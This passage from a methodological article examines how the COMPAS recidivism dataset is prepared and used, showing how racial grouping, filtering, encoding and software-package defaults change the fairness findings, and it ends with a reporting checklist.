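| People | 3,696 | 2,454 | 1,064 | 3,518 | 4,760 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 36.1% | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 37.7% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 58.1% | 50.7% | 33.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 55.7% | 58.3% | 62.1% |

The four smaller groups had a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than white defendants. Merging them with white defendants therefore slightly widens the gap with Black defendants. Merging them with Black defendants makes the gap with white defendants much smaller, because the merged group combines the highest false positive rate in the data with the lowest.

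The choice of how to group defendants should affect the race coefficient in ProPublica's regression even more. With white defendants as the reference category, the coefficients were 0.477 for Black defendants, −0.428 for Hispanic defendants and −0.826 for people labelled Other. Averaging the coefficients, weighted by group size, gives a rough estimate of the results with merged groups.

| Comparison | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates | Gap in positive predictive values | Race coefficient |
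|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black with white | 21.4 points | 19.7 points | 3.8 points | 0.48 |
| Black with everyone else | 22.8 points | 22.7 points | 4.7 points | about 0.64 |
| Everyone else with white | 14.2 points | 14.7 points | 3.0 points | about 0.25 |

A study that used the same people and scores as ProPublica but compared white defendants with everyone else would find a race coefficient about half as large. That coefficient would correctly describe the average difference between white and other defendants, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of how COMPAS scores Black defendants.

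Whether the gap in positive predictive values is statistically significant also depends on which groups are compared. The gap is 1.9 times its standard error between Black and white defendants, 2.6 times between Black defendants and everyone else, and 1.5 times between white defendants and everyone else. Only the second exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96.

*Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) shows how much the racial gap in the ten-point score depends on the reference group. The study predicted what Black defendants' average score would have been if they had belonged to another group but had the same age, sex, juvenile record and number of prior offences. Their actual average was 5.28. The linear model predicted 4.78 if they had been white, 4.41 if Hispanic and 4.13 if in the Other group, which here included Asian and Native American defendants. The adjusted gap is therefore 0.50 points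 when the reference group is white defendants and 1.15 points when it is the Other group. A random forest, which does not assume straight-line effects, gave nearly the same results.

### Hispanic defendants

Studies that keep only Black and white defendants leave out the 509 Hispanic defendants in the filtered file. In *The Biased Algorithm*, Hamilton (2019) objected that researchers and the media had largely ignored this group, although Hispanic people are the largest minority in the United States, and argued that tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for minorities. Hamilton compared Hispanic with non-Hispanic defendants in ProPublica's data and reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants.

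In a comparison of Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants, the non-Hispanic group is 56 percent Black and 37 percent white. Its average false positive rate lies between the very different rates for Black and white defendants, so a Hispanic rate close to that average would not mean that Hispanic and white defendants had similar rates. Comparing Black, white and Hispanic defendants as three separate groups would avoid this problem.

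ProPublica's tables suggest what a three-way comparison might show, since Hispanic defendants make up more than half of the four smaller groups combined. If they resemble the rest of those groups, COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to a smaller share of Hispanic defendants who did not reoffend than of white defendants who did not reoffend. The label was wrong for 44 percent of the people in the smaller groups who received it and 41 percent of the white defendants who did. A claim of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants would then have to rest on how often the label was correct for those who received it, instead of on the false positive rate.

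*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compares Black people, and separately Hispanic people, with everyone else in the dataset. It found bias against both groups with all three of its causal methods. With the other variables held constant, the estimates for Hispanic people were 5 to 9 percent higher than for the rest of the population. A simple regression was 82 percent accurate for Hispanic people and 88 percent accurate for everyone else.

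The finding of bias against Hispanic people is hard to reconcile with ProPublica's regression, in which Hispanic defendants' odds of a higher score were about a third lower than those of comparable white defendants. The choice of comparison group cannot explain the conflict, because adding Black defendants to the group raises its scores, which should make Hispanic defendants' scores look even lower. The two analyses must differ in the outcome, the covariates or the method, and until someone identifies which, the evidence that COMPAS scores are biased against Hispanic defendants is weak.

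### What published studies do

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed how 142 publications on fair classification handled such choices. The publications used 36 datasets in total, and many used more than one, making 280 pairs of publication and dataset. For each pair, annotators searched the publication, its appendices and any available code to find out how the researchers had prepared the data.

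Sixty-nine of the publications used COMPAS data, and 59 of these gave enough information to reconstruct how they had coded race.

| Treatment of race | Publications |
|---|---|
| Dropped some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six groups | 1 |
| Not enough information | 10 |

Simson and colleagues found eight different ways of handling racial groups among the 59 publications. The most common was to keep only Black and white defendants. Fifty-three publications used only two groups, and only the one that kept all six had separate groups for Asian and Native American defendants. Few publications described their choice, and even fewer justified it.

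The two-group format therefore hides differences in which groups studies compare. A study comparing Black and white defendants measures a different quantity from a study comparing white defendants with everyone else, even if both call the variable "race" and the dataset "COMPAS". Readers cannot tell which comparison the 10 undocumented publications make.

Documentation was poor for other datasets too. Of the 262 publication–dataset pairs that involved a prediction task, 41 (16 percent) did not give enough information to identify the predicted outcome, and 23 (9 percent) did not make clear which characteristics, such as race or sex, the researchers wanted to protect from discrimination. The annotators could not reconstruct the input variables in 98 cases and had to guess them in another 34, so half of the experiments had unclear inputs. Source code was available for only 108 of the 280 pairs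 (39 percent).

Researchers can document a choice clearly and still get it wrong. Ten of the 22 publications that used a German credit dataset reported extracting people's sex from it, but the column they used does not contain that information. But readers can find such a mistake when researchers describe what they did.

Simson and colleagues found that none of the 36 datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability, but no publication used that information. Small groups can disappear from an analysis because the dataset lacks the relevant column or because a researcher merges that column's categories.

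The main review covers work published up to mid-2021. Simson and colleagues then checked papers from two 2023 conferences and found that COMPAS was still the third most used dataset, in 8 papers. Race, sex and gender remained the most studied characteristics. That check did not examine how the papers coded race, so it cannot show whether two-group comparisons had become less common.

### The bank marketing experiment

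Simson and colleagues tested whether such choices affect results, using a dataset on a Portuguese bank's telephone sales calls rather than COMPAS. The models predicted whether a customer would open a term deposit after a call.

Nine publications in the review used the bank data, in seven ways. These set-ups differed in which of two versions of the dataset they used, whether they treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and where they divided age into two groups. Simson and colleagues recreated all seven set-ups and trained 13 standard prediction models on each, averaging the results over ten random splits of the data.

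They then ranked the models within each set-up, once by predictive performance and once by fairness. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the positive predictive value with the share of actual subscribers that a model identifies. The fairness measure was the difference in that share between the groups where it was highest and lowest. They calculated how well the rankings from different set-ups agreed using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

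The average correlation was 0.75 for performance and 0.04 for fairness. A researcher choosing the most accurate model would make a similar choice in every set-up, but the fairest model in one set-up could be among the least fair in another. In one run, a model ranked second-fairest in one set-up and second-least fair in another. Simson and colleagues also found unstable rankings when they repeated the experiment with algorithms designed to be fair.

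The figure of 0.04 does not isolate the effect of coding, because some of the set-ups protect different characteristics. A model that treats age groups alike will not necessarily treat married and single customers alike. Chance probably also contributed. The fairness measure uses only customers who opened a deposit, and the best and worst models' fairness scores differed by only 0.10 on average, so small random changes could reorder the models. Rankings were more stable under a fairness measure based on all customers, and Simson and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample.

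The experiment is a good reason to distrust claims that one algorithm is fairer than another when those claims are based on a single version of a dataset. It is less relevant to ProPublica's findings, which concern one existing score. The tables above show directly how regrouping affects the results for that score.

### Turning race into numbers

Researchers who train their own models on the COMPAS data also choose how to encode race, because most models require numeric inputs. One-hot encoding works as it does for age bands, but ordinal encoding makes little sense for race because the labels have no natural order.

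Numbering racial groups in an arbitrary order can still appear to work. In alphabetical order, African-American is 0, Asian 1, Caucasian 2, Hispanic 3, Native American 4 and Other 5. A straight line through ProPublica's six race coefficients, weighted by group size, comes within 0.14 of the actual coefficient for each of the four largest groups. For Native American defendants it gives −0.55 instead of 1.39, but there are only 11 of them, so they hardly affect the overall fit. The close fit is a coincidence of alphabetical order, and different names for the same groups could produce a very different result.

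Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of the people in it. If the outcome is a medium or high COMPAS score, the codes in the two-year file are 0.59 for Black defendants and 0.35 for white defendants. All groups fit in one column, ordered by average outcome, but the codes for small groups are unreliable. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with five people from the COMPAS data. The sample has one Black person, who has a higher-risk label, and one Hispanic person, who does not. Their codes are 1 and 0, so the input repeats the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

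Regularisation reduces this problem by making the model rely less on the codes. One method, smoothing, moves each group's code towards the average for everyone. For a group of *n* people with average outcome *y<sub>group</sub>*, the code becomes

$$\frac{n}{n+m}\,y_{\text{group}}+\frac{m}{n+m}\,y_{\text{all}}$$

where the researcher chooses *m*. With *m* set to 100 and the group sizes in the filtered file, the code for Black defendants would be 97 percent their own average, while the code for Native American defendants would be only 10 percent their own average. The other method adds a random number to each person's code during training, so that the model cannot rely on exact values.

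Mougan and colleagues compared one-hot encoding race, target encoding it and leaving it out. They trained logistic regression, neural network and boosted tree models on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The models predicted whether COMPAS had given someone a medium or high score, not whether the person reoffended. Their 11 inputs included race, sex, marital status, language and custody status.

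Including race improved the models' scores for ranking people by at least 0.04, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mougan and colleagues give the largest improvement as 0.8, which must be a misprint because the range above guessing is 0.5. Including race also made the gaps between groups up to ten times as large. Without regularisation, target encoding gave about the same results as one-hot encoding, but with the strongest regularisation it often gave the same results as leaving race out.

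In the logistic regression, random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 gave the best compromise between fairness and performance. The fairness gaps fell most of the way to their lowest level and overall performance dropped only slightly, but performance fell sharply for Asian and Native American people. Smoothing helped the logistic regression and the neural network but made almost no difference to the boosted trees. Mougan and colleagues suggest this is because trees split people by the order of their codes, which smoothing largely preserves.

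They conclude that one-hot encoding consistently discriminates more than target encoding. But the two perform alike until regularisation weakens the information about race, so the improvement comes from the regularisation. Noise of 0.3 exceeds the 0.24 difference between the codes for Black and white defendants in the two-year file. In a linear regression with race as the only input, this noise would shrink the weight on race to about a sixth. Researchers could probably get a similar result by limiting the weights on one-hot columns.

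Mougan and colleagues also give every racial group equal weight when they add up unfairness. This is a problem because a random error for Asian people, who make up less than 1 percent of the data, counts as much as a real difference for Black people, who make up 44 percent. Small groups are a concern in their test of combined categories too, where joining race with marital status produced 46 groups. The largest gap in the share of higher-risk people correctly identified rose to 0.16, compared with 0.015 for race alone and 0.08 for marital status alone, even when the models did not use these variables. The largest of many gaps between small groups will usually be big by chance, so this increase is not clear evidence of extra discrimination.

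The results of Mougan and colleagues apply to new models that imitate COMPAS scores, not to the racial gaps in COMPAS itself.

### When two groups are enough

The best argument for comparing only two groups is that the smallest groups contain too few people. If Native American defendants reoffended at the same rate as the four smaller groups combined, the filtered file would contain about seven who did not reoffend, and changing one person's risk label would change the false positive rate by 14 percentage points. Asian defendants would include about 20 non-reoffenders, so the margin of error for their false positive rate would be roughly 17 points either way. ProPublica's regression has the same problem. Its 95 percent confidence interval for Native American defendants' odds of a higher score runs from slightly below white defendants' odds to 18 times those odds.

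Simson and colleagues suspect that two practical factors also encourage studies of only two groups. Many fairness methods work only with two groups, and researchers who want to compare a new method with older ones tend to copy the earlier set-up. They say researchers should state whether a method works with more than two groups, and should report the uncertainty for small groups instead of removing those groups. They also warn that leaving minorities out of research makes it seem acceptable to leave them out of real systems.

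Small samples justify not publishing separate error rates for the 42 Asian and Native American defendants, but not dropping the 509 Hispanic defendants. With about 325 Hispanic non-reoffenders, the margin of error for the group's false positive rate would be around 4 points, small enough to detect a gap like the one between Black and white defendants. Merging the smallest groups into Other keeps those defendants in the analysis, but readers can learn little about them from the merged group's results because nearly nine in ten of its members were already labeled Other.

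Some recent work takes this middle course. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, merged Asian and Native American defendants into Other and one-hot encoded the four remaining groups. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) criticises the common practice of comparing Black defendants with all others, and describes a version of the data with separate columns for five groups. None of the five columns is for White defendants, presumably because they are the reference category.

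Lee and colleagues show that comparing two racial groups can miss differences within them. They trained a model to predict reoffending and penalised it when its predictions were associated with protected characteristics. When the penalty was based only on whether someone was white, the average predictions for white and non-white defendants moved closer together, but differences remained among the non-white groups and between men and women. A penalty based on sex, age and all four racial groups also reduced these differences. In one version, their measure of the differences between subgroup averages fell from 0.34 to 0.13, while prediction error rose from 0.215 to 0.220.

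Even with four racial groups, subgroups become small when a study also divides people by sex and age. Lee and colleagues found that some differences remained among the youngest and oldest defendants, and they attribute these differences to the small number of people in those subgroups.

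## Software versions of the dataset and tests that vary many choices at once

Few researchers prepare the Broward records themselves. Most download one of ProPublica's files or load an already filtered and coded version from a software package, so they adopt someone else's choices by default.

### One name for several tables

Papers from 2026 that use "the COMPAS dataset" report anything from 5,278 to 60,789 rows. The largest figure comes from *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, which counts scores instead of people. The raw data have a separate row for each type of score. Only a third of the study's rows are general recidivism scores, so its average score of 3.6 mixes the risks of reoffending, violence and missing court. About 31 percent of the rows come from probation, which ProPublica excluded. These differences may help explain why the study found bias against Hispanic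 people when ProPublica's regression suggested the opposite. Repeating the analysis on pretrial recidivism scores alone would test this.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) uses 11,750 records, seven fewer than ProPublica's pretrial group. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses 11,001, the number left after the unexplained loss of the last 756 person numbers, and describes its label as reoffending within two years. If its data are that intermediate group, they include 670 people without a matching case and about 3,100 whom ProPublica later removed for having too little follow-up. For both sets of people, a label of "no reoffending" is weak evidence that they did not reoffend within two years.

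Sometimes the source file has to be inferred from the row count. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports 6,392 rows after deleting incomplete records and randomly discarding people from the larger outcome group until both groups were equal. Half of the rows, 3,196, are therefore reoffenders. The filtered file has only 2,809 reoffenders, so the study almost certainly started from the two-year file. Percentages can be even less informative. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), 60 percent of the people are Black, the rest are white, and 47 percent reoffended, which fits the Black and white defendants in either file.

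Online catalogues also host versions with different outcome variables. SoBigData's *Compas* covers over 4,000 people and uses COMPAS's own risk bands as its classes, with low and medium combined. OpenML, a site for sharing machine-learning data, has a version based on ProPublica's survival file for violent reoffending, but its target is any recorded new offence. Its column for days between screening and arrest has 531 different values, and the thirty-day rule would allow at most 61, so this version does not apply the rule.

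### What the software packages load

AIF360 (AI Fairness 360), a toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, applies ProPublica's filters to the two-year file, as do Responsibly and mlr3fairness. The table in the R package fairmodels, documented as *Modified COMPAS dataset*, also has 6,172 rows. The tables in the four packages still differ from one another.

| Package | Outcome | COMPAS score included | Default groups | Age |
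|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | New offence within two years | No | White and everyone else; men and women | Years and bands |
| Responsibly | New offence at any time | Yes | Race and sex, as recorded | Years and bands |
| mlr3fairness | Either | Yes | Men and women | Years and bands |
| fairmodels | New offence within two years | No | Six racial labels | Two yes/no columns |

The choice of outcome changes the base rate. In the two-year file, 3,471 people have a new offence at any time and 3,251 have one within two years. Responsibly's loader counts offences at any time by default, but its *Fairness Analysis of COMPAS by ProPublica* counts only those within two years. mlr3fairness documents both columns. A model that predicts one column with the other among its inputs can get most of its answers from that input, because everyone who reoffended within two years also reoffended at some time.

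AIF360's default racial coding merges Black defendants with the four smaller groups, which shrinks the gap in false positive rates by a third. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses AIF360's data for its standard preprocessing and describes the two groups as African-American and Caucasian. With the default coding, the group described as African-American would also contain Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants. A second AIF360 loader has an option to keep only Black and white defendants, so readers cannot tell which people a study compared from the package name alone.

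Other defaults affect the inputs. AIF360 keeps age in years and adds one-hot columns for the age bands, so a linear model can combine a slope with steps and fit a curved age effect better than with bands alone. Lale, another Python library, applies one-hot encoding and 0/1 coding of protected groups only if the user turns on an option, so two people who call the same function can get different data. Fairlearn, a third toolkit, appears to have no COMPAS loader, so its users must get the file elsewhere.

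In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) present FairGround, a package intended to make such defaults visible. It documents how it prepares 44 datasets and lets users change each step. For methods that accept only two groups, it merges racial categories into a majority group and a minority group. Black defendants are the largest group in the Broward files, so a rule based on group size would compare them with everyone else, whereas AIF360 compares white defendants with everyone else.

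### Auditing COMPAS or training a new model

An audit compares the scores COMPAS gave with what people did afterwards. A training study fits a new model that predicts reoffending from columns such as age and prior offences, and its fairness results describe that model. The AIF360 and fairmodels tables cannot be used for an audit because they leave out the COMPAS score. Data choices affect audits and training studies differently.

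| Choice | Audit of COMPAS's error rates | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus of reoffenders | Inflates positive predictive values, leaves false positive rates alone | Raises predicted risks and can raise false positive rates |
| Cutoff | Changes the size of the gaps | The researcher sets a new one |
| Coding of age and priors | No effect | Can change any prediction |
| Racial groups | Change the gaps | Change the gaps and possibly the training |
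| Random split into training and test data | No effect | Can change all results |

The clearest example is the surplus of reoffenders, which multiplies the odds of reoffending in the two-year file by 1.44. If it affects all kinds of defendants equally, a logistic regression trained on that file gives a 50 percent risk to someone whose risk would be 41 percent in the corrected data. With a 50 percent cutoff, this model labels more people as future reoffenders than one trained on the corrected data, including more who do not reoffend. COMPAS's own false positive rates stay the same. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* balances the two outcomes, which raises predictions further, so a 50 percent risk there corresponds to about 36 percent in the corrected data.

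Papers sometimes confuse recorded outcomes with COMPAS's predictions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines its target as whether a defendant "is predicted" to reoffend within two years, but the two-year column records what happened. COMPAS's predictions are in other columns.

A model built without the COMPAS score can also produce results similar to COMPAS's. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses the 5,278 Black and white defendants in the filtered file, with seven inputs that include neither race nor the COMPAS score. Its logistic regression was right for 67.1 percent of the people it was tested on, and the shares of Black and white defendants it predicted would reoffend differed by 26 points. COMPAS's higher-risk label was right for 65.8 percent of all 5,278, and the shares given that label differed by 24.5 points. Age, sex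 and criminal record are enough to produce a gap as large as COMPAS's, but this does not show how Northpointe's formula produces its own gap.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) also retrained a model on the Broward records, this time to predict violent reoffending. It estimated that a fairness constraint on detention decisions would raise violent reoffending among released defendants by 9 percent. This estimate applies to the retrained model and could change depending on how non-violent reoffenders are coded, which differs between ProPublica's two violent-recidivism files.

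Chance in training also affects the results. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models trained on the same data can have very different error rates for each group. When it combined many models, the gap in false positive rates on COMPAS data was only 1.8 to 3 percent. Researchers who compare only a few individual models may therefore mistake noise for unfairness. But averaging cannot remove a gap that all the models share, so the small gap probably also depends on other parts of the set-up. It is no reason to doubt ProPublica's 21-point gap, which comes from one fixed set of scores.

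*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 7,214 people and found that race had almost no influence on the COMPAS score but did influence its errors. However, its measure of each variable's separate influence on the score was zero for every variable, even age, which Northpointe says is part of the formula. The zero for race is therefore weak evidence that race doesn't affect the score.

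*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) converts COMPAS scores into probabilities before auditing them, and reports a logarithmic accuracy of −0.740, where higher is better. If the logarithms are natural, giving everyone a 50 percent risk would get a better score of −0.693. COMPAS ranks people better than chance, so the poor result must come from the conversion. Treating deciles as probabilities therefore adds error to an audit.

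### Running every combination of choices

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists the choices that could reasonably be made, repeats the analysis for every combination of them and reports all the results. Psychologists developed the method after many published findings failed to replicate. In *One Model Many Scores* (2023), Simson, Pfisterer and Kern adapted it to algorithmic fairness, using US census data to predict who has public health insurance.

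They varied nine choices, including whether to drop small racial groups, how to bin age and income, whether to use one-hot or ordinal encoding, which type of model to train and where to set the cutoff. Each choice had two to five options, which made 61,440 combinations. For every resulting model they calculated the equalised odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either the false positive rate or the true positive rate (the share of actual cases a model identifies). The results covered the entire possible range, from 0 to 1.

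Simson and colleagues calculated how much of this variation each choice explained. The method of splitting the data into training and test sets explained 37.5 percent, its interaction with the cutoff 31.3 percent, and the cutoff alone 8.1 percent. No other choice or combination explained as much as 1 percent, and neither the encoding of categories nor the binning of age was among the ten most important. This ranking may not hold for COMPAS, where age and prior offences dominate the predictions.

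In a second experiment, Simson and colleagues kept the models fixed and varied only how they evaluated them. They evaluated each model in 28 ways, by merging racial groups, leaving some groups out, or testing on one part of the population, such as Los Angeles County. For 94.5 percent of the models, the fairness measure varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 under one evaluation and a perfect score of 0 under another. They call the deliberate use of this freedom to choose an evaluation "fairness hacking".

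Small groups probably cause much of the spread, because the measure is the largest gap among nine racial groups, and the smallest group makes up 0.01 percent of the data. Comparisons between the thousands of Black and white defendants in Broward are much more stable.

A multiverse analysis of ProPublica's error rates would need only 24 combinations. It would apply or drop the thirty-day rule, keep or remove the surplus of reoffenders, and use two score cutoffs and three racial comparisons. The regression would need 216, because age and prior offences could each be coded in three ways. The surplus is a known error, so results that include it are useful only for comparison with earlier papers and should not count as equally reasonable as results without it.

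*A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) applied a related idea to ProPublica's data, the "hacking interval", which is the range of results a researcher could reach through permitted choices. One version uses an explicit list of choices, such as which new variable to add. Another allows any model that fits the data well enough, and the study used it to examine predictions for individual defendants. This second version covers modelling choices nobody thought to list, but not decisions about which records to include.

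Studies that compare fairness methods also find unstable results. Friedler and colleagues (2019) showed that encoding choices affect the fairness that researchers report. Simson and colleagues (2025) instead kept the preparation standard and varied the data. They tested seven methods and a baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five random splits each, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and many changed the results by 0.01 or less. Standard preparation makes studies comparable, but a ranking from COMPAS alone is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on other data.

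### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should not use COMPAS data as a generic example for testing fairness methods. Such tests treat recorded arrests as the truth about offending. Counting only violent offences may not solve this problem because, according to evidence they cite, the chance of arrest for a violent crime also varies with race. They also object that the two-year window runs past the pretrial period.

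Selection is a further problem because records can show whether someone reoffends in the community only if that person is free. If judges release Black and white defendants by different standards, the two groups with observed outcomes are selected differently. A method that equalises error rates among released defendants may not equalise them among everyone a court assesses.

A method that works in theory may not make decisions fairer, since judges can ignore a score or follow it more readily for some defendants than for others. Bao and colleagues also describe experiments that ignore what the data represent. Some papers treat a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want because the software labels it "positive".

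Bao and colleagues blame publishing habits for the dataset's popularity. Reviewers expect results on familiar data, and researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment. A paper that leaves out COMPAS may therefore risk rejection, and each paper that includes it strengthens the expectation. Bao and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon criminal justice data. They recommend working with specialists in the field, documenting datasets and, where a paper only needs an illustration, using well-designed simulations.

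The usual reply is that a new method needs a comparison with older ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but keeps COMPAS because the paper improves on a method that others had demonstrated on the same data, and it presents the results only as a technical comparison. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* also acknowledges the criticism, and reduces race to two groups to compare its method with models that can handle only two.

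This reply is reasonable only if both studies use the same version of the data. A gap in false positive rates between AIF360's default groups is not comparable with one between Black and white defendants alone, nor is accuracy on a balanced file comparable with accuracy on the original. For a fair comparison, a researcher has to rerun the older method on identical rows, columns and splits. If that work is needed anyway, a simulation or a better-documented dataset would often serve as well. The mlr3fairness package includes the COMPAS data with a warning not to benchmark new methods on them.

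### Which files recent papers use

Barenstein published the correction for the surplus of reoffenders in 2019, but researchers still regularly use the uncorrected two-year file. *Exploring Equality* (2025) uses its 7,214 defendants, and *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy* uses 7,212 pairs of predictions and outcomes. In 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches* used the same file, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* repeated the error rates ProPublica calculated from it. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* and AIF360 use the filtered file, which also has the surplus. No row count in these papers matches the 6,216 people in the corrected file.

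The surplus inflates the risks that newly trained models predict, and it can also affect comparisons with human judgement. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) trained a model on 6,214 cases from the file and used the other 1,000 as a test set, for which 400 people had made 20,000 predictions. Forty-seven percent of the test cases reoffended. If those cases are a random sample of the file, about 138 belong to the surplus, and without them the rate would be about 39 percent. The surplus would therefore make people who expected reoffending to be common look more accurate than they were.

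### A worked reporting checklist

A short table is enough to make a COMPAS result reproducible. This example reports the racial gap in false positive rates.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Audit of COMPAS's general recidivism score |
| File | ProPublica's `compas-scores-two-years.csv`, 7,214 people |
| Filters | No thirty-day rule |
| Follow-up | Two years from screening; people screened after 1 April 2014 removed, leaving 6,216 |
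| Outcome | `two_year_recid`, a new recorded offence in Broward County |
| Score cut | 5 and above counts as higher risk |
| Groups | 3,139 Black and 2,132 white defendants, as labelled by the sheriff's office; 945 others left out |
| Encodings | None needed for error rates |
| Result | False positive rates of 44.8% (Black) and 23.5% (white) |

The last part of the checklist gives the results under alternative choices. The published counts are enough for six of the 24 combinations.

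| Version | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates | Gap in positive predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported above | 21.4 points | 20.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Surplus of reoffenders kept | 21.4 points | 19.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Black defendants and everyone else | 22.8 points | 23.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Everyone else and white defendants | 14.2 points | 16.0 points | 5.1 points |
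| Thirty-day rule, surplus kept | 20.3 points | 21.2 points | 5.5 points |
| Thirty-day rule, surplus kept, only scores of 8 and above | 9.2 points | 18.5 points | 2.4 points |

*The false positive rate and positive predictive value are higher for the first group in each comparison (Black defendants unless stated), and the false negative rate is higher for the second.*

Both thirty-day versions keep the surplus because the published tables do not show how many of the filtered file's reoffenders belong to it. Anyone with the file can remove the surplus reoffenders by screening date and fill in the other combinations. For a newly trained model, the encodings entry would list every input and its coding, for example "age in years, priors as a count, race left out". The checklist would also need the software version, loader options, training and test split, random seeds and the probability threshold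 for predicting reoffending.
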